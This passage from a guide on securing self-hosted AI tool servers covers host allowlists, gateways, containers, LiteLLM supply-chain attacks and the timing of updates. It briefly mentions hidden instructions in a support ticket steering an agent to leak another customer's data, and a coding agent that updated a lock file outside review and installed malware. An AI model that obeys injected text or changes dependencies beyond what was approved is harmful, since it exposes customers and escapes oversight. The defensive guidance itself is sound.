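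Matching an exact command doesn't fix the version of the code it runs. One of Anthropic's example rules allows `npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem .`, which doesn't specify a version, so the command would still match after the publisher released a malicious update. Amp deliberately ignores versions, though it blocks package-runner options that could bring in other code. JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* shows a rule that includes the address of a particular package registry. That controls where the package comes from, but the firm still needs to pin the package's version.

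The firm can avoid this problem by allowing only addresses that begin with `https://tools.example.com/`. In Claude Code, an allowlist with only address rules blocks every local server that a user adds. The gateway then determines which approved server each request reaches.

VS Code requires this rule even for servers already in the registry. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, the managed allowlist has taken priority since version 1.145 for servers that the editor itself manages, so a server in the registry won't run if it doesn't match the allowlist.

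A rule in one host application doesn't apply to another. VS Code can also run Claude and Codex sessions, but it disables them by default when Copilot's managed settings are present, because those sessions can't enforce the settings. An administrator can allow them, but they will then run without Copilot's rules for tool servers. Employees can also avoid the rules if they can install another AI application, so the firm has to control which host applications they use.

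*MCP-DPT* surveyed defences and found that most protect individual tools, with less protection for host applications, network connections and the supply chain. Copilot's allowlists have since added some protection in the host, but they differ between applications, so an administrator can't assume that an allowlist works the same way in each one.

The firm should therefore test each host application by trying to add a harmless server that isn't on the allowlist. It should repeat the test after updates, because an update can change how the rules work. Before version 2.1.259 of Claude Code, a firm could use the allowlist to exclude servers defined in `managed-mcp.json`, a file that gives every user the same servers. Since that version, most of those servers load without warning even if they aren't on the allowlist, and the firm has to block them with a denylist.

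### What the gateway does with an email

Suppose a support worker asks the agent to reply to a customer. With a gateway in place, the call could go as follows.

1. The worker signs in with a company account, and the host application sends the gateway a token issued for that worker.
2. The gateway requests the email server's tool list and compares each definition with the approved hash. It removes new or changed tools before the list reaches the model, and alerts the security team.
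3. The model calls `send_email`. The gateway checks that the worker belongs to the support group and that the group may use this tool.
4. The gateway passes the request to the email server with the worker's identity. The server exchanges this for a credential that works only for that worker's mailbox and expires within minutes.
5. The server sends the message, and the gateway records who made the call, what the inputs were and what the server returned.

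Each worker needs a separate identity because the email server acts for all 20 of them. If they shared one key, the log wouldn't show who sent a message, and the firm couldn't revoke one worker's access without changing the key for everybody.

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can take at one time. An attacker who copied the server's memory could access recently used mailboxes for a few minutes, but one who stayed on the server could keep collecting new credentials as workers sent email. The NSA notes that the protocol doesn't require tokens to expire, so the firm has to set up expiration itself.

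The firm can also set permissions in some host applications. Managed settings for Claude's desktop app can set a permission for each tool, so the firm could block `delete_email` there as well as at the gateway. If an administrator made a mistake in one place, the other would still block the tool.

The NSA says the log should record each call's exact inputs and, where possible, a hash of the result. For `send_email`, the inputs include the full text of customers' messages, so the log needs the same protection as the mailboxes. The firm could instead store only the recipients and a hash of the text, which would reduce the risk of exposing messages but leave investigators with less evidence.

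A gateway can enforce these rules only on traffic that passes through it, so the email server should accept connections only from the gateway. The firm can compare the server's log with the gateway's to find calls that bypassed the gateway. The NSA warns that proxies for inspecting MCP traffic are limited and immature, and advises caution when they handle sensitive data.

The fake Postmark package would have passed all these checks, because its code would have added the blind copy after the request left the gateway.

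### The container and its outgoing traffic

To catch the blind copy, the firm has to watch what the server sends out. The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that allows only specified addresses and methods, or data-loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information leaving the network.

For the email server, the proxy would allow connections only to Postmark and to the internal service that issues mailbox credentials. To detect an extra recipient in a message to Postmark, the firm would also have to decrypt the traffic at the proxy and compare the recipients with those the gateway had approved.

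The firm could more simply compare the gateway's log with Postmark's record of delivered messages. An address that appears only in Postmark's record would reveal the copying. The comparison wouldn't prevent the first few emails from being copied, but the firm could run it every hour and shut down the server as soon as it found a mismatch.

The container also limits what hostile code can reach on the machine. The firm should run the server without administrator rights, make its program files read-only and keep other folders out of the container. It should also block the cloud's metadata service and give the machine's role only the permissions the server needs. The NSA recommends built-in operating-system controls such as AppArmor and seccomp on Linux. AppArmor can restrict which files a program opens, and seccomp restricts the requests it can make to the operating system.

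Network limits in a host application can't replace these controls. For example, VS Code's network filter covers the editor's built-in browser and web-fetching tool, but it can't control where the shared email server sends data, because that server runs on another machine.

### The gateway as a target

A gateway can reach many servers and often stores keys for them. An attacker who controls it may be able to use all of those servers, change the permissions and delete the logs. Attackers targeted LiteLLM at least three times in 2026.

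On 24 March, attackers published LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 with malware that searched for cloud keys, login keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that LiteLLM doesn't own. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that the malware could also spread through Kubernetes and install a backdoor.

PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM. Users of the official container image weren't affected, because that image had fixed dependency versions and didn't use the hijacked packages. A rule that allowed the gateway to contact only approved addresses would probably have stopped the theft on machines that installed the packages, since the malware sent the data to a separate domain.

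The next attack exploited a flaw in LiteLLM's own API key check. The gateway put users' keys into a database query unsafely, so an attacker could use a specially written key to read the gateway's database and possibly change it. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM to its Known Exploited*, reports that attackers began using the flaw in late April, days after it became public.

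By June, attackers were exploiting another flaw, similar to the one OX Security had found in LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* describes two functions that let users preview a tool server before saving it. The functions accepted a stdio configuration and ran its command on the gateway's machine. Any user with a valid key could run commands this way, even one with few permissions.

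Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai found that attackers didn't need a key if they also exploited a flaw in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw, but it's unclear whether they also used the Starlette one. LiteLLM fixed the preview functions in version 1.83.7 and restricted them to administrators.

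The firm should therefore review, build and pin the gateway as carefully as the email server. It should put the administration pages on a separate network, turn off the preview functions if nobody needs them, and copy the logs to a machine the gateway can't change. Mailbox credentials should come from a separate service, so the gateway doesn't store a permanent key for each mailbox. An attacker who took over the gateway could still send email as any signed-in worker, but wouldn't get keys that kept working after the firm shut the gateway down.

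### Updates and withdrawal

A new version of the email server goes through the same steps as the old one. The reviewers compare its code, dependencies and tool definitions with the approved versions. If only `send_email` has a new hash, they need to read only that definition, though they still have to check the code changes. The firm should keep the old image in case the update fails, unless the old version has a serious flaw.

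To learn about such flaws, the firm should follow the publisher's security notices, the project's issue tracker and public vulnerability databases, as the NSA advises. The firm can then use the inventory to find which machines run the affected version.

If the firm finds malware in the email server, it should withdraw it in this order:

1. Block the server at the gateway, which stops new calls from every host application immediately.
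2. Disconnect the container from the network, and save its image and logs for the investigation.
3. Cancel the server's Postmark key and any mailbox credentials it has received.
4. Block the server in the host applications.
5. Remove its entry from the private registry, but keep control of its old web address.

Blocking the server only in the host applications would be slower. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot downloads the settings at login and refreshes them hourly, so a worker might still use the server for up to an hour after the firm blocked it. In Claude Code, interactive sessions disconnect from a centrally provided server once they read the new settings, but automated runs stay connected until they finish.

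The firm should also tell staff why a blocked server has disappeared. When Claude Code blocks a server that a user has already set up, it removes the server from the user's list without explanation. A worker who thinks the tool is broken might look for a replacement in a public registry.

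## When is self-hosting worth its cost?

Self-hosting a tool server is worth the cost when the tool handles private data that no vendor already holds and the organisation has people who can keep the server patched. Without those people, a vendor's server or no tool at all is usually safer.

### What the firm pays

The main burden of self-hosting for the 300-person firm would be staff time. Someone has to review the email server before it runs and again at each update. Someone also has to watch for new flaws every day, including weekends, and have the authority to shut the server down at night. If the shared server breaks, all 20 support workers lose their email tool, whereas a broken package on a laptop affects one worker. Staff also have to wait while reviewers check new tools.

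No independent study seems to have measured these costs for tool servers. The closest evidence is a vendor survey, Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026). Stacklok, which sells a platform for running tool servers, questioned 300 senior technical leaders at companies with at least 500 employees. Of the 100 who worked at software companies, 40% said implementation or running costs were an obstacle, and 64% named security. But only 11% of respondents were building or using tool servers in production, so many answers must reflect plans more than experience. The survey also doesn't give the costs in hours or money.

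Checking a malware scanner's alerts is one small part of the work of self-hosting. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that monitored 1,596 packages at a large software company for 37 days and raised 1.24 false alarms a day, which the researchers say took only a few minutes to check. At the same rate per package, the scanner would raise a false alarm about every 19 days on a server with 69 packages, like the one Corelight tracked. Reading the code of a new release takes much longer than checking an alert.

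Larger organisations can spread some of the work of self-hosting over more servers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a private registry and gateway take 150 hours of work a year and each server behind them takes another 40. Running one server would then take 190 hours a year, while running ten would take 550, or 55 per server.

### Staff who don't wait for approval

Staff may bypass a slow review. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one tool server installed, and one in 12 of those developers had a high or critical security finding. Snyk says developers often set up these servers outside central review, but it doesn't report how many were unapproved. Snyk sells security tools for developers, and its sample included early adopters of one of its products.

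Another vendor, Reco, found that 80% of the AI tools in its data had no IT oversight, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*. That figure includes browser extensions, so the rate for tool servers alone could be quite different. The security company dope.security looked at 10,000 devices for *MCP Servers Are the New Shadow IT* and found tool servers in use in every department, so a firm that checked only its developers' laptops would probably miss some.

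None of these figures show that slow approval causes unapproved use. Some employees may not know that there is an approval process.

An AI agent can also bypass the process. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a coding agent that updated the lock file of a machine-learning experiment during the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM. The update downloaded and ran the malware. The experiment was outside the company's monitored systems, and the company found the infection because of an unusual load on the machine.

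Self-hosting a server doesn't ensure that anyone has reviewed its code. Microsoft's *MCP09* counts internal servers as "shadow" servers if they bypass normal review. For example, a developer might set up an email tool server in the firm's cloud account without anyone checking the code.

UpGuard describes a three-person security team that looks after 500 employees, 40 of them active developers, and considers it likely that at least one unapproved server is running there. A team of that size can't review every request in depth. It could promise an answer within two working days for tools that use only public data or data the tool's vendor already holds, and save the full review for other requests. If the number of unknown servers in the usage logs then falls, the faster process is probably helping.

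### How long should an update wait?

A firm that runs its own server can choose when to install updates. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes two opposing risks. Old software accumulates unpatched flaws, while a new release may contain something harmful that nobody has found yet. A simple model shows how a delay affects both:

`p(d) = h × S(d) + r × e × d`

- `p(d)` is the yearly chance of compromise if the firm waits `d` days before each update.
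- `h` is the number of hijacked releases a year among the packages the server uses.
- `S(d)` is the share of hijacked releases still undetected after `d` days.
- `r` is the number of security fixes a year.
- `e` is the daily chance that someone exploits an unpatched flaw.

As the firm waits, the first term shrinks because other people have time to find the malware, and the second grows because known flaws stay open. Adding the two terms is a good approximation when both are small.

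All the inputs here are invented. Suppose `h` is 0.02, or one hijacked release every 50 years, and `r` is 4. `S` is 1 on the day of release, 0.2 after one day and 0.05 after seven. For a server on the public internet, `e` is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 a day. If the firm waits one day:

1. The risk from hijacked releases is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%.
2. The risk from unpatched flaws is 4 × 0.0005 × 1, or 0.2%.
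3. The total is 0.6% a year.

For a server that outsiders can't reach, suppose `e` is ten times lower, at 0.00005.

| Server | No delay | One day | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the internet | 2.0% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Closed to outsiders | 2.0% | 0.42% | 0.24% |

A one-day delay is best for the open server, but a week is better than a day for the closed one. Taking the server off the internet helps more than adjusting the delay. With a one-week delay, the closed server's risk is less than half the open server's lowest risk. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* also lists reducing internet exposure among the most effective ways to prevent attacks.

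Freezing a server and never patching it is a bad strategy, even inside the perimeter. If the four fixes came out evenly over a year and the firm installed none of them, each would be missing for about half the year on average. The risk from unpatched flaws would then be 4 × 0.00005 × 182.5, or about 3.7%, compared with 2.0% from installing every update immediately, and it would keep growing in later years.

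### How long do hijacked releases stay available?

The model's most important assumption about waiting is that other people find malware quickly, which they usually do for popular packages. The times below come from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns*.

| Hijacked package | Time until discovery or removal | Source |
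|---|---|---|
| chalk, debug and others | About 2 hours | GitHub |
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI |
| axios | About 3 hours | Datadog Security Labs |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | PyPI |
| Packages in the s1ngularity attack | About 4 hours | Datadog Security Labs |

PyPI reports that the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for much longer than the 40 minutes that LiteLLM's developers reported. PyPI measured from the upload to the quarantine and published the steps in between, so its figure is probably more accurate. In that time, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates from the download rate that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version without a pin.

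A one-day delay would have avoided all five attacks, but they are well-known cases that people noticed quickly. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, who argued for such delays in November 2025, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. If the other two lasted longer, `S(7)` for his sample would be 0.2, four times the invented value. Using 0.2, the closed server's risk after a week would be 0.54%. A week's delay would then be better than a day's only if more than about 26% of hijacked releases were still undetected after one day.

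Some malware stays on public registries for years. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, mentions one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and was downloaded 37,100 times while it was on PyPI, from March 2021 to November 2024. Waiting for any practical period before installing it would not have protected the people who downloaded it.

Tool servers may also have fewer people watching them than a library like axios. A seven-day delay on version 1.0.16 of the fake Postmark package would have ended on 24 September 2025, two days before the public malware record appeared. A firm might reasonably wait longer for a little-known server than for a popular library.

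*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install the update first and discover the malware. The LiteLLM case partly supports this objection, since PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users. But researchers and automated scanners can examine a release without using it in a real system, which is how Koi's scanner flagged the fake Postmark package. If everyone waited a week, detection would probably be slower, but it wouldn't stop.

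Few projects had chosen to delay dependency updates by spring 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, and identified 135 early adopters of its delay setting, or about 9%. Of the projects that set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days. The security company Semgrep also uses a week for its own developers and says in *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* that this causes very little friction. These choices show that a week is workable, but not that it's the best delay for a tool server.

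### Emergency fixes, and the attacks of autumn 2026

The firm shouldn't apply the same delay to urgent security fixes. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing an ordinary update, but it proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). PyPI also suggests a delay of three days and advises developers to scan for vulnerabilities so that security fixes don't have to wait.

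In the model, a firm that installed all four security fixes immediately and waited a week before installing any other update would reduce its risk to about 0.1%, whether or not the server was open to the internet. The true figure would be higher because the firm would need at least a few hours to test a fix and might not recognise one, since many flaws in tool servers have no entry in public databases. An attacker could also present a hijacked release as an urgent fix, so the firm should look for an independent security notice before skipping the delay.

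Some attacks start before a patch is available. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that attackers had exploited 23.43% of the vulnerabilities in its list of known exploited flaws by the day each one was published. This figure can't be used to calculate `e`, because the list leaves out the many flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. But it does show that fast patching isn't enough and that the firm still needs to limit what the server can reach.

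AI-assisted attacks are likely to increase `e`. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen such attacks rise since September. The attackers' tools exploit familiar weaknesses, but search for them faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost than people can. The NCSC warns that these tools can find an unprotected API in minutes.

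It's unclear how much `e` has risen. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200. Both figures predate the autumn attacks.

Security fixes are becoming more frequent too, which increases `r`. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. As of early November, experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

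In the model, these increases would shorten the best delay if they were large enough. Waiting seven days instead of one reduces the hijacking risk by 0.3 percentage points but leaves each flaw open for six more days. The two effects cancel out when `r × e` is 0.0005. For the closed server, `r × e` is 0.0002, so a week stops being better than a day once either input reaches 2.5 times its current value. For the open server, an eightfold rise in either input would make immediate updates as safe as a one-day delay. If `e` rose tenfold on that server, the risk would be 2.0% with no delay, 2.4% with one day and about 14% with seven.

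The NCSC's latest advice for internet-facing systems is to patch "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC gave this advice on 1 December, after OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network in all twelve runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Successful runs cost a median of $168. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the test doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against a real firm.

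Attackers who get into an internal network could use the same tools there, so the firm can't assume that `e` will stay low for a closed server. Muncaster mentions a 2025 study by Backslash Security that examined 7,000 tool servers and found hundreds open to anyone on the same local network. Until there's better evidence on `e`, the firm should install urgent fixes immediately on both kinds of server and delay ordinary updates by about three days. A three-day delay would have avoided the five attacks in the table, and it would hold back urgent fixes that go unrecognised for less than half as long as a week's delay would.

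### Four possible decisions

The firm can decide on each tool by reading the table below from the top and choosing the first row whose conditions all hold.

| Data | What the tool can do | Publisher | Staff capacity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, or already held by the vendor | Read, or act only within the vendor's service | The vendor itself | Someone can check and limit the tool's permissions | Use the vendor-run server |
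| Private | Read, or take actions that the firm can check | Known, and still fixing flaws | Staff can review updates and install urgent fixes within a day | Freeze a public package and run it inside |
| Private | A few specific actions | None that the firm trusts | Developers can write the server, maintain it and cover absences | Write it in-house |
| Anything else | Anything else | Anything else | Anything else | Refuse the tool for now |

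The vendor-run option comes first because it takes the least work and, under these conditions, gives no new company access to private data. In-house code comes after public packages because the firm has to write and maintain more code itself. Refusal is for tools that nobody can maintain or that have unlimited powers, such as a server that runs any shell command on a machine that holds customer data.

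If the ticket system's vendor offers a tool server, the firm should use it, because the vendor already holds every ticket. The server should have permission to read only the support team's tickets.

If Postmark ran a remote server for the firm's email tool, the first row would apply here too, because Postmark already handles the messages. Otherwise the firm should take the code that Postmark publishes, fix the version and run it in-house. At least two people need to know how to update and withdraw the server, so that one is always available. If the only option were an email package from a stranger, the firm would have to write its own server or refuse the tool.

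There is also a good case for writing the email server in-house instead of using Postmark's code. The support team only needs to reply to tickets, so the firm's own server could look up the customer's address instead of letting the model choose the recipient. Hidden instructions in a ticket could still make the model include another customer's details in the reply, so the ticket tool should return only the current customer's records. Postmark's code is the preferred option in the table because it takes less work, but the narrower in-house tool would be safer if the firm has two developers with enough time.

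**A five-person company.** A company with five employees and no security staff should also use the ticket vendor's server, and its mail provider's server for email if there is one. Running its own servers is hard to justify. If each employee works 1,700 hours a year, the 190 hours in the earlier example would be about 2.2% of the company's working time, compared with 0.04% for the 300-person firm. A small company might manage with a simpler setup, but the only person who understood it would sometimes be away when an urgent fix came out.

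If the mail provider doesn't offer a server, the company can do without the email tool. The agent can write the reply in the chat window, and an employee can check it and paste it into an email. Handling 30 emails a day this way would take about 21 hours a year, at ten seconds each.
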